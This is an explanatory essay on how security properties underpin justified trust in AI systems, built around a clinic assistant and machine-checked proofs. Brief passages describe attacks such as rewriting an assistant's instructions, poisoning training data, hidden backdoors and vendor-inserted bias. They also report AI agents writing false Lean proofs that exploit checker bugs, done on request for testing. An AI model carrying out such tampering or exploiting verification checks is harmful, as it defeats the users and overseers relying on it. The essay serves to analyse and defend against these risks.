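# Security as a Ground for Trusting AI Systems: Data Quality, Confidentiality, Authentication, Non-repudiation and Availability

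## Trust, trustworthiness and the five security properties

Computer security is the branch of engineering that keeps computer systems dependable when people try to make them fail. Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cite security as a reason to trust those systems. They say that nobody has tampered with the data, confidential information stays confidential, the system checks who its users are, a record proves who did what, and the service stays up. Each of these assurances depends on a security property, a condition that should hold even when someone attacks the system.

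A clinic might use an AI assistant that listens to consultations, writes the notes, looks up earlier records and, with a doctor's approval, sends prescriptions and referral letters. Similar products are on the market. In October 2026 the company Heidi launched Heidi II, which extends its software from writing up visits to carrying out tasks, according to *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026). The doctor relies on such an assistant for notes that match what the patient said. The patient relies on the conversation staying within the clinic, the pharmacist relies on each prescription having come from a doctor, and the manager needs the assistant to be running when the clinic opens. If a dose is wrong, all of them will want to know who approved it.

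The core of the assistant is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It produces a summary or a letter by adding one piece of text after another. The model's behavior comes from training rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. In training, a procedure runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that later predictions are slightly better. There are often billions of weights. They are stored in an ordinary file, so a thief can copy them and an intruder can alter them, but a person who opens the file cannot tell from it what the model will do. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when surrounding software lets it act through tools. The model writes a request to fetch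 a record or send a prescription, and another program carries it out. The agent's principals are the doctor and the clinic, on whose behalf it acts.

People differ on how much of this counts as "the system". Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?*, listed six meanings of the word, from a single component to the whole arrangement of hardware, software, staff and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly mean the component, while a business usually needs the whole. Anderson added that some products with security certificates for their hardware broke badly when they ran a particular application. The wide meaning is the useful one for the clinic, because a well-guarded model does little for a patient if the receptionists share a password.

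### Trust, trustworthiness and "trusted" parts

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when its failure could harm them. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify relying on the system, whether or not anyone does. Either can exist without the other. A doctor might sign every note unread although the AI assistant that writes them invents symptoms, while a colleague might refuse to use a very good assistant. Stanton and Jensen (2021) made the same distinction in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withdrew in 2023. They argued that users respond to the trustworthiness they perceive, and built a scoring model of user trust on that idea.

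"Willingness" slightly overstates what happens in practice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined trust as "accepted dependence" and allowed that the acceptance might be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. Patients and doctors may be in that position. *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (Lewis, 2026) called for rules to protect patient privacy and control over recordings before such assistants become compulsory. Avižienis and colleagues also proposed observing trust from outside, by how little provision one party makes for another's failures. By this measure, a clinic that files the assistant's notes unread trusts it more than a clinic that checks each one, whatever their staff would say in a survey.

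Engineers use "trusted" in a third sense, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Anderson, following the US National Security Agency, calls a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy (the statement of what the system must protect), and trustworthy if it will not fail. An agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is Anderson's example of someone trusted but not trustworthy. In this sense the assistant becomes trusted as soon as the clinic connects it to the patient records, however good or bad it is. The label describes how much damage the component could do, so a careful designer keeps trusted parts few and small. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), explained that flaws in a protection mechanism do not show up in ordinary use, so people have to find them by techniques such as line-by-line inspection,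 which work only on a small and simple design. A file of several billion weights is far too large and complex for this.

### Malice and accident

Anderson describes the aim of security engineering as dependability "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". A system needs reliability, the continuity of correct service, to withstand error and mischance, such as a failing disk, a slip of the hand or a bug in an update. It needs security when there is also an adversary. Avižienis and colleagues cover both reliability and security with one causal chain, in which a fault leads to an error in the system's state and the error may lead to a failure of the service. A bug in the assistant's software is a fault, a wrong digit in the draft prescription is an error, and the service fails when the pharmacy receives the wrong dose. Many errors never cause a failure because the doctor catches them. In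 this model, an attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, a weakness that lets it in.

Malice and accident should be kept apart because they call for different evidence. The textbook *Schneider on Security* traces the difference to incentives. Computers become more attractive targets as people depend on them more, but that dependence doesn't make earthquakes or thunderstorms more frequent. A clinic can run its assistant on a thousand ordinary consultations and estimate how often it mishears a dose. It learns much less from those consultations about an attacker, who will look for a case that nobody tried. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

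A threat model narrows the task by stating who might attack, with what access and for what end. Calling the assistant "secure" means little without saying against whom. The clinic's threat model might include a criminal gang with no account that wants a ransom, a receptionist with a valid login who is curious about a neighbour, a patient who wants opioids and can send in documents for the assistant to read, and an employee of the vendor who can reach the weights. Insiders belong on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in shared computer systems was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and Anderson names a bank's own staff as the main threat to its bookkeeping, with about one percent of branch staff fired each year, mostly for petty dishonesty.

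### The five properties

A glossary entry, NIST's *information assurance*, brings together the five properties that matter here: availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and non-repudiation.

Integrity is the absence of unauthorised change to data, a model or a record. In the clinic, it fails if an intruder deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's file before the assistant reads it. Data quality is broader and covers how fit data are for their use, including their accuracy, completeness and timeliness. If a nurse typed the wrong allergy, the record may have integrity and still endanger the patient. The usual tool for detecting change is a hash, a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. The vendor publishes the hash of the weights it tested, the clinic computes the hash of the file it received, and if the two match, the clinic can take the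 files to be the same. However, an ordinary hash uses no secret, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the published hash will pass the check.

Confidentiality means disclosing information only to those entitled to it, and it can fail without a break-in. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (November 2026) described a US healthcare organisation that cut off access to an AI tool for clinical decisions after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Under Anderson's distinction between privacy and confidentiality, the patients have a right to privacy, and the staff have a duty of confidence towards them to uphold that right.

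When somebody tells the assistant to send a prescription, two checks should follow. Authentication checks that a person, program or message is what it claims to be, which here means confirming that the request comes from a particular doctor. Authorisation then determines what that doctor may do, such as prescribe for this patient. Authentication gives only short-lived assurance. If a doctor logs in and walks away, the next person to sit down can use the open session. According to the *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), authenticating the other party to a connection provides confidence at "the time of usage only".

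Non-repudiation means having evidence good enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action or statement afterwards. If a doctor denies having approved a dose, the clinic needs more than a log entry that its own administrator could have typed. A digital signature can supply that evidence, because only the holder of a secret key can make it and anyone can check it with a mathematically linked key that the signer publishes. To sign a prescription, the doctor's software typically computes the prescription's hash and combines it with the secret key. The checker then uses the public key to see whether the signature fits the prescription's hash, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one digit of the dose. A code made with a password that the doctor and clinic share would not settle the dispute, because either of them could have produced it. ITU accordingly defines a digital signature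 as protecting against forgery even by the recipient. The signature proves only that somebody used the secret key, so a thief who has stolen the key can make signatures identical to the doctor's.

Availability means that authorised users can use a service when they need it. Anderson recounts that when the WannaCry malware infected machines at several British hospitals in May 2017, the hospitals closed their networks to limit the infection. They then had to close their emergency departments too, because X-rays reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town. The hospitals had standby generators but no standby network. A clinic whose doctors have stopped taking their own notes is becoming similarly dependent on the system that takes them.

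### Where the list came from

*The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to Today* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2012) reports that the main concern in the 1950s and 1960s was the reliability of rare and expensive machines, which were protected mostly by controlling who could enter the room. Military agencies then sponsored the research until the early 1980s and put confidentiality first. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder reported that specialists sorted security violations into three kinds: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, the last of which included "firing a bullet into a computer". The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the triad. Cherdantseva and Hilton trace the triad under that name to NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1986 and 1987, where it was meant to explain the broad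 aims of security to managers in words they would understand, not to define security completely. Around the same time Clark and Wilson argued that unauthorised modification was the greatest threat to businesses, and in 1988 the Morris worm, the first denial-of-service attack on the internet, secured availability's place in the triad.

Cherdantseva and Hilton date the addition of authentication and non-repudiation to the triad to 1998, when information assurance emerged as a discipline. However, ITU's 1991 standard already included both among its five security services, along with access control, confidentiality and integrity. It defined availability but did not make it a service. Also in 1998, Parker called the triad dangerously incorrect and proposed six goals, including the usefulness of information for its purpose. Cherdantseva and Hilton concluded that the set of goals is neither fixed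 nor given.

The five properties are also not independent of one another. Avižienis and colleagues treat authenticity as the integrity of a message's content and origin, and non-repudiation as the availability and integrity of the identity of its sender or receiver. On that reading, authentication and non-repudiation are special cases of the triad. So if an administrator can edit or delete the clinic's approval records unnoticed, the clinic loses non-repudiation as well as integrity.

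The paper by Avižienis and colleagues came out of a different tradition, research on fault-tolerant computers, which had worked on a common vocabulary since 1980. It originally defined dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Dependability comprises availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security shares availability and integrity with dependability and adds confidentiality. Since every real system fails sometimes, the paper gives a second definition as a criterion, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody therefore has to decide what is acceptable. The attributes can also conflict. For example, an emergency override that lets any doctor open any patient's record improves availability but weakens confidentiality.

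Industry came to a similarly broad view of trustworthiness. On 15 January 2002, after a year of well-publicised computer viruses, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo headed "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates told them to choose security whenever it competed with new features, named availability, security and privacy as key aspects, and called trustworthiness "a much broader concept than security". Michael Howard, who had briefed Gates on the subject, recalled in Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the four pillars were security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Business practices concern the company's conduct, which a customer cannot establish by examining the software.

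The computer scientist Jeannette Wing carried the list over to AI. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, counted six overlapping properties that "trustworthy" had come to mean in computing: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI systems Wing added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical collection and use of data, and left room for more. Part of the reason lies in what a proof about a system has to assume. For conventional software, Wing writes the task as

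E, M ⊨ P

which reads: in environment E, system M satisfies property P. M might be the clinic's booking program and P the rule that no two patients ever get the same slot. For a model that has learned from data, Wing proposes

D, M ⊨ P

where D stands for the data, including data the model has not yet met. Here P usually involves probabilities, and it cannot hold for every conceivable D, because a model is meant to work only on the kinds of data its setting produces. Somebody has to specify those kinds in advance, and Wing saw a danger of circularity, since the assumptions that go into the specification may be the same ones that went into building the model. An assistant whose developers tested it on recordings from quiet consulting rooms may mishear doses in a noisy one, while the hash of its weights still matches the vendor's to the last digit.

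## Why security is needed for justified trust and why it is not enough

The clinic cannot read the assistant's weights, so its reasons for relying on the assistant come from outside the model. The vendor tested it, other clinics have used it, and for months the notes have been right. All of this evidence concerns the past, and that is where security comes in:

1. Good reasons for relying on an AI system come mainly from tests and past use.
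2. Evidence from tests and past use applies to the system now running only if that system, and the conditions it works in, are still the same in the respects that matter.
3. Without security, an adversary can change the system or its conditions, and nobody need notice.
4. So without security, evidence from tests and past use stops being a good reason for relying on the system.

If this is right, the other evidence for trusting an AI system depends on the system's security. A vendor's figure of 99% correct doses describes the copy the vendor tested, and the clinic needs a reason to believe the figure also holds for the copy it uses with patients.

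### How evidence carries over

Engineers in dangerous industries already treat evidence as tied to a particular system in a particular setting. They write a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The developer must state the scope in which the case is valid, and the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Security engineers write similar documents, and *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) uses an industry standard's definition, in which the argument covers "a defined application in a defined environment". According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), changes to a system's design, operation or surroundings might invalidate the evidence,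 so developers must analyse how each change affects the safety case.

That last method is for developers who know that they have changed something. If an intruder rewrites the assistant's standing instructions, nobody is notified, and the clinic keeps citing tests of a system it no longer runs.

Only some changes in conditions are changes "in the respects that matter". Moving the weights to an identical server is not, but switching to a cheaper microphone might be. For a language model, the conditions also include the text it receives, such as its instructions, the patient's record and any letters that arrive with a referral. An attacker who alters any of this text can take the assistant outside the conditions in which it was tested without touching the weights.

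A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Let *t* be the share of correct outputs in the tests, *u* the probability that the system and its conditions are still relevantly as tested, and *v* the share of correct outputs if they are not. The share of correct outputs to expect is then

u × t + (1 − u) × v

An accidental change may leave the system's accuracy, *v*, only slightly below its tested accuracy, *t*. An attacker can choose *v*, so a cautious clinic assumes it is zero. The clinic can then expect at least *u* × *t* of outputs to be correct, where *u* is the probability that the running system is the one that was tested. If *t* is 0.99, that is 94% of outputs when *u* is 0.95, but only about half when *u* is 0.5. More tests of the vendor's copy make the estimate of *t* more precise but don't change *u*. Only evidence about security or new tests of the running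 system can raise *u*. Even then, *u* is more a judgement than a measurement, because attackers adapt to whatever the clinic does.

The argument supports some of the five security properties better than others. Integrity and authentication bear directly on *u*, since they concern who can change the model, its instructions and its records. Non-repudiation matters to the track record, because a log of past errors that the vendor can quietly edit is poor evidence of past performance. But a leaked conversation or an afternoon's outage doesn't make the assistant's doses any less accurate. People want confidentiality and availability mostly for their own sake, as things they rely on the system to provide.

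Security is needed for justified trust, but much actual trust has other sources. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, distinguish a model's trustworthiness from the cues users judge it by, such as the interface, documentation and on-screen explanations. Users often use mental shortcuts to process these cues. Liao and Sundar report that Jacovi and colleagues proposed testing whether trust is warranted by changing the model's trustworthiness and seeing whether the user's trust changes with it. Tampering is a severe version of that test. An attacker who replaces the model behind a clinic's AI assistant leaves the logo, layout and fluent prose in place. Most doctors would go on trusting the assistant as before, so the clinic can't count on them to notice the change.

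### No adversary, or little to lose

Some systems have no serious adversary. A retired engineer who runs a small model on a disconnected laptop to sort holiday photographs needs working backups but little protection from attack. Earlier evidence about the system still applies because nobody is trying to change anything. An assurance case can state this kind of condition as an explicit assumption. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* gives the example of assuming that threat agents have no physical access to the system. The case then relies on the assumption instead of on security, so it is only as sound as the assumption.

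Assumptions about attackers can go out of date. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for many years people found very few bugs that could make the proof checker of Lean, a computer language for writing and checking mathematical proofs, accept something false. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 many were discovered in Lean and other proof checkers. The software had the same kind of flaws as before, but looking for them now took much less effort. A clinic that left attackers out of its threat model because an attack needed rare skill would have to revisit that decision.

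Low stakes are another reason to tolerate insecurity. In one of Stanton and Jensen's two worked examples, a student uses an AI system to choose music. Stanton and Jensen rate the risk at 2 out of 10 and the system's security at only 30%. If someone tampers with the system, the student hears a bad song. This case is consistent with the argument that justified trust requires security. A security failure still invalidates the evidence about how well the system chooses music, but the student has so little to lose that they don't need strong evidence and hardly need to trust the system.

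A fair estimate of the stakes, though, covers everything an intruder could reach through the music program, not only its output. The program may hold the student's payment details or share a password with an email account. In the same example, the student rates privacy as more important than security, and the system scores zero for privacy.

People might also rely on a system because someone else will pay if it fails. Stanton and Jensen borrow the sociologist Gambetta's phrase "economizing on trust" for contracts and rules of this kind, which reduce how much people have to worry about trust but don't adequately replace it. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) describes a scale of trust whose lowest step is "deterrence-based trust", where one party acts with confidence because the other has so little room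 to misbehave. The researchers who created the scale counted that step as distrust. A clinic may reasonably buy an assistant because the vendor has promised to cover any damages, but that promise gives patients little reason to trust the assistant, since it doesn't prevent a wrong dose.

### Outputs that people can check one by one

A more serious objection is that some outputs, most clearly mathematical proofs, contain the evidence a reader needs to check them. If a reader can check an answer directly, the history and security of the system that produced it don't matter.

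*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking in Lean. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI system had written in 11 days.

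The same month, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also published a Lean version of the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can have a machine check a Lean proof, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Even if an intruder had altered the model's weights a week earlier, a proof that passed the check would still establish the theorem. In this case, the premise that good reasons come mainly from tests and past use is false, so the conclusion that security is needed no longer follows for the model.

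Readers must now place their trust elsewhere, first of all in the statement that was proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it but accepts the statement itself without an error. The worrying case is the reverse, where a statement is true and provable but isn't the one the reader has in mind. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 theorems. For about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The code for one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, covers a corollary instead.

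Reading a theorem's statement can be hard work. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions for an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. The author thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was the AI system's success in proving the theorem from them.

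A Lean check also covers only the Lean text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's Lean proof with the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and found that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can repair or replace the argument on the way, and Lean will accept the result. If the Lean statement is faithful, readers can rely on the check to know that the theorem is true, but it does not assure those learning the method from the paper that each written step is correct.

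People who rely on machine-checked proofs also have to trust the checker. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was bogus, but Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged that a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explained that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel one hour after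 they received the report.

The episode divided specialists over how useful a second checker is. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura drew the opposite conclusion because fooling both checkers had taken two distinct bugs. Three weeks later, the evidence was mixed but on balance favoured de Moura. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists a kernel flaw that an OpenAI researcher found using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited it, and nanoda caught both. A false proof based on another flaw got past both the kernel and nanoda.

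Users can add to what they have to trust without meaning to. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a very short, absurd proof with Lean's check marks beside it. Lean's kernel worked correctly, but the proof used a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted parts, and for one piece of text, the compiled code gave a different result from Lean's logic. Listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed the extra one.

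By October 2026 the checkers were much stronger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced one that comes with a proof of its own consistency, and a second version in another programming language, so that a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. Claude models wrote the first checker and its consistency proof under close human supervision. That proof relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, and on the consistency of a version of set theory. Some assumptions always remain, but these are small and many people have examined them. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians ran the new checker on it. Breitner, who created the checker, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

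Finally, somebody has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat, his computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people will never run such a check. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he called this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). It is at least an appeal to several authorities who could contradict one another. Those authorities still need a genuine copy of the checker and an unaltered statement, so integrity still matters, but only for a few public files that are far easier to guard than an AI company's whole system.

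Proofs are unusual in that mathematicians have a complete definition of a correct one, and checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. The clinic's prescriptions meet the first condition only in part. Software can compare a dose with the drug's safe range and stop a tenfold error, but a dose within the range may still be wrong for the patient. The doctor has to check the notes by remembering the consultation or listening to it again. A doctor who does this for every note needs little other evidence about the assistant's accuracy, but saves little time by using it.

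Checking an output, even with a perfect proof, can substitute only for the integrity of the system that produced it. For example, a flawless referral letter is no evidence that the conversation behind it stayed inside the clinic, or that the assistant that wrote it will be running tomorrow.

### Adding qualities up

A buyer with figures for accuracy, privacy, security and so on still needs a way to combine them. Stanton and Jensen's draft contains an explicit one. It uses nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each characteristic the user judges its pertinence, meaning how much it matters in this setting, and its sufficiency, meaning how good its measured value is given the risk. In symbols, for a characteristic *c*,

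pertinence: p_c = q_c / (q₁ + … + q₉)

sufficiency: s_c = m_c / r

perceived technical trustworthiness = p₁s₁ + … + p₉s₉

where *q* is the user's rating of importance from 1 to 10, *m* the measured value as a percentage and *r* the risk from 1 to 10. Dividing by the sum of the ratings makes the nine pertinences add up to 1.

The score represents perceived rather than actual trustworthiness. Stanton and Jensen offered their numbers as illustrations and called for research on how to measure almost every quantity in the model.

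Their medical example has a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care, with the risk at its maximum of 10. The weights printed in the draft do not match the doctor's ratings. The ratings add up to 65, so accuracy, with a rating of 9, should have a weight of 9/65, or 0.138, where the draft has 0.12. Security should have 3/65, or 0.046, where the draft has 0.07. Working from the raw ratings gives these results:

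| Characteristic | Rating | Weight | Measured value | Sufficiency | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 0.138 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.0125 |
| Reliability | 9 | 0.138 | 95% | 0.095 | 0.0132 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 0.138 | 85% | 0.085 | 0.0118 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 0.046 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.0046 |
| Security | 3 | 0.046 | 99% | 0.099 | 0.0046 |
| Explainability | 10 | 0.154 | 75% | 0.075 | 0.0115 |
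| Safety | 10 | 0.154 | 85% | 0.085 | 0.0131 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0.154 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.0000 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.031 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.0025 |

The total is about 0.074, which is about 74% of the 0.1 that a perfect system would score with the risk at 10. If the system's security fell from 99% to zero, so that anyone could change the diagnoses, the total would drop to about 0.069, a fall of 6%. This is partly because the doctor gave security a low rating, but even with a rating of 10, losing all security would lower the total by only 18%. Raising the risk would not give security more weight, because the same risk divides every term and leaves security's share of the total unchanged.

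This may be about right as a description of psychology, since a doctor who seldom thinks about security would hardly miss it. But it would be a mistake to use it as a rule for deciding whether to rely on the system. The sum treats the nine values as separate facts, so accuracy still contributes its full 0.0125 after security is gone. The 90% accuracy figure came from tests, however, and without security anyone could have altered the system since then. The doctor no longer knows that the figure applies, and the same is true for reliability, resiliency and safety.

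A threshold rule avoids this trade. It sets a minimum for each characteristic the system needs and rejects any system that falls below one of them, however well it does on the others. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework published after the draft, is consistent with this approach. It calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and leaves the choice of threshold values to human judgement. It also says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. Under any minimum above zero, a system with no security fails. The medical system Stanton and Jensen describe also fails, because its accountability is zero. The doctor had given accountability the highest possible rating for importance, because the doctor would have to take full responsibility, but the sum still came to three-quarters of the maximum.

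Thresholds also have drawbacks. With a minimum of 80%, a system at 79% fails and one at 81% passes, even though patients would be unlikely to notice the difference. Quality above the minimum doesn't count, so a threshold can't be used to rank two systems that both pass. A sensible buyer might apply the minimums first and then use a weighted sum to choose among the systems that pass. Security is also hard to express as a percentage. A system might stop 99% of known attacks and still be compromised by one of the rest, so a security minimum is better described in words, with reference to a threat model.

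### Secure for whom

A system can meet every minimum security requirement and still be a bad one to rely on. It may be unfair, and NIST calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable. It may also work reliably for someone other than the person who depends on it.

In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that we judge other people's trustworthiness by their ability, benevolence and integrity. As Toreini and colleagues quote them, ability is a set of skills that gives someone influence in a specific domain, and benevolence is how far we believe the other party wants to do good to us. Integrity means adherence to "a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable". This integrity is a trait of character and has little to do with the security property of the same name. A corrupt treasurer's account books may have integrity in the security sense, because nobody has changed them without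 authority, even though the treasurer is dishonest.

Benevolence is an odd quality to attribute to a program. Liao and Sundar describe Lee and Moray's adaptation for machines, which replaces ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it operates) and benevolence with purpose (why somebody developed it). Security helps protect performance and process from attack. It does not affect the purpose, which the developers and their customers chose.

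Suppose the vendor of the clinic's assistant takes money from a drug company and adds a standing instruction to list that company's painkiller first. The weights still match their published hash. The assistant checks who each doctor is, keeps conversations private, records every approval with a valid signature and never goes down. No one has made an unauthorised change, since the vendor is entitled to edit the instructions. Security even protects the arrangement, because the clinic can neither read the instruction nor remove it. A backdoor also serves another party, but covertly, and even the vendor may not know about that party. The definitions of the security properties all depend on somebody deciding who is "authorised" or "entitled", so if the vendor decides, the assistant counts as secure when it does what the vendor permits.

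The Future of Life Institute (2021), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, raised this problem in its comments on Stanton and Jensen's draft. It asked for the model to include loyalty, either as a new characteristic or within an existing one such as accountability. By loyalty it meant how far a system successfully serves or adopts somebody's goals and interests. In the medical example, a system loyal to the hospital might keep down the cost of care, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce the doctor's liability. The institute wanted the system to be loyal to the patient, as a human doctor should be. It also objected that the model's "user" is the doctor, although a wrong diagnosis harms the patient. The ratings support this objection, since the doctor gave privacy 2 out of 10, the lowest of the nine, although the privacy at stake is largely the patient's.

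Adding loyalty to the sum would achieve little, because with a rating of 10, a completely disloyal system would score only 17% less than an otherwise identical system that was completely loyal. Loyalty makes more sense as a minimum requirement, but the clinic then has to say whom the system should be loyal to. Loyalty can't mean complete obedience to the patient, because a patient who wanted opioids would then get them. The institute's comparison with a doctor's duty suggests that the system should serve the patient's interests rather than the patient's wishes, and the institute accepted that a system might be loyal to several parties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from fair deliberation across society.

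People can rely on an assistant for some tasks before settling all of this. Toreini and colleagues note that one party may trust another while thinking it deficient in one of the three qualities, and that a careful statement of trust specifies what the other is trusted to do and when. A patient might trust the assistant to write down what was said but not to choose between two painkillers. To extend that trust to the choice of drugs, the clinic would need evidence that no security audit supplies, such as who pays the vendor, what the contract forbids, and how often the assistant's suggestions differ from those of a pharmacist with no financial interest in the choice.

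## Data quality and data integrity

A vendor that says its data is sound and has not been tampered with needs separate evidence for each claim, because the first is about data quality, or fitness for use, and the second is about integrity.

Data quality depends on how the data are used. A list of patients' addresses from 2019 may be good enough for a study of how far people travel to a clinic but useless for mailing test results. Data managers usually divide quality into six dimensions: accuracy (the values are true), completeness (nothing necessary is missing), timeliness (the values are recent enough), consistency (records don't contradict one another), validity (each value has a permitted form, such as a real date) and uniqueness (no patient appears twice). Training data can meet all six standards and still be unfit because they don't resemble the cases the model will handle. Integrity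 doesn't vary with the use in this way, because it depends on whether every change to the data was authorized.

In the penicillin allergy example, if a nurse entered the allergy correctly and nobody has touched it since, the record has both quality and integrity. If the nurse entered it under the wrong patient, the record has integrity but not quality. If a receptionist with no right to edit medical records then notices the mistake and moves the allergy to the right patient, the record's quality improves, but it loses its integrity. If an intruder deletes a correctly entered allergy, the record loses both.

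The receptionist's correction makes the patient safer, but the clinic should still object to it. Someone who could make this change could also have made a wrong one, and the file no longer shows what the doctor saw when prescribing last month. The clinic needs an authorized person to make the same correction and log it.

Data integrity keeps data unchanged, including any errors it already contains. If a pharmacist checks a set of records in March, integrity means that the check still counts in June, but records that nobody checked may be wrong even if they haven't changed.

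### From the web page to the clinic

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list seven states of information in an AI system: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that classical data governance covers only the first. For the clinic's assistant, the main places where data can go wrong are these:

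| Stage | A failure of quality | A failure of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A web page was false when its author wrote it | Someone breaks into a medical site and rewrites a page |
| Filtering | The filter keeps fluent nonsense | Someone edits the filtered files without authority |
| Labelling | A tired worker marks a wrong dose as correct | Someone changes labels after reviewers approved them |
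| Training | The examples are accurate but unlike the clinic's patients | Someone slips extra files into the approved set |
| Documents read at run time | A prescribing guideline is out of date | An intruder edits a patient's record |
| The agent's memory | The assistant saves a wrong summary | Someone without access rights adds an entry |

An attacker can poison a model, by planting data that make it behave as the attacker wants, without changing any file they had no right to change. Anyone may publish falsehoods on their own website, and a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) will copy them exactly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still classes data poisoning as an attack on integrity, as security researchers generally do. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the model, because its developer never authorised the attacker to shape its behaviour. But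 a check for tampering with the web page or the dataset would not detect this kind of poisoning.

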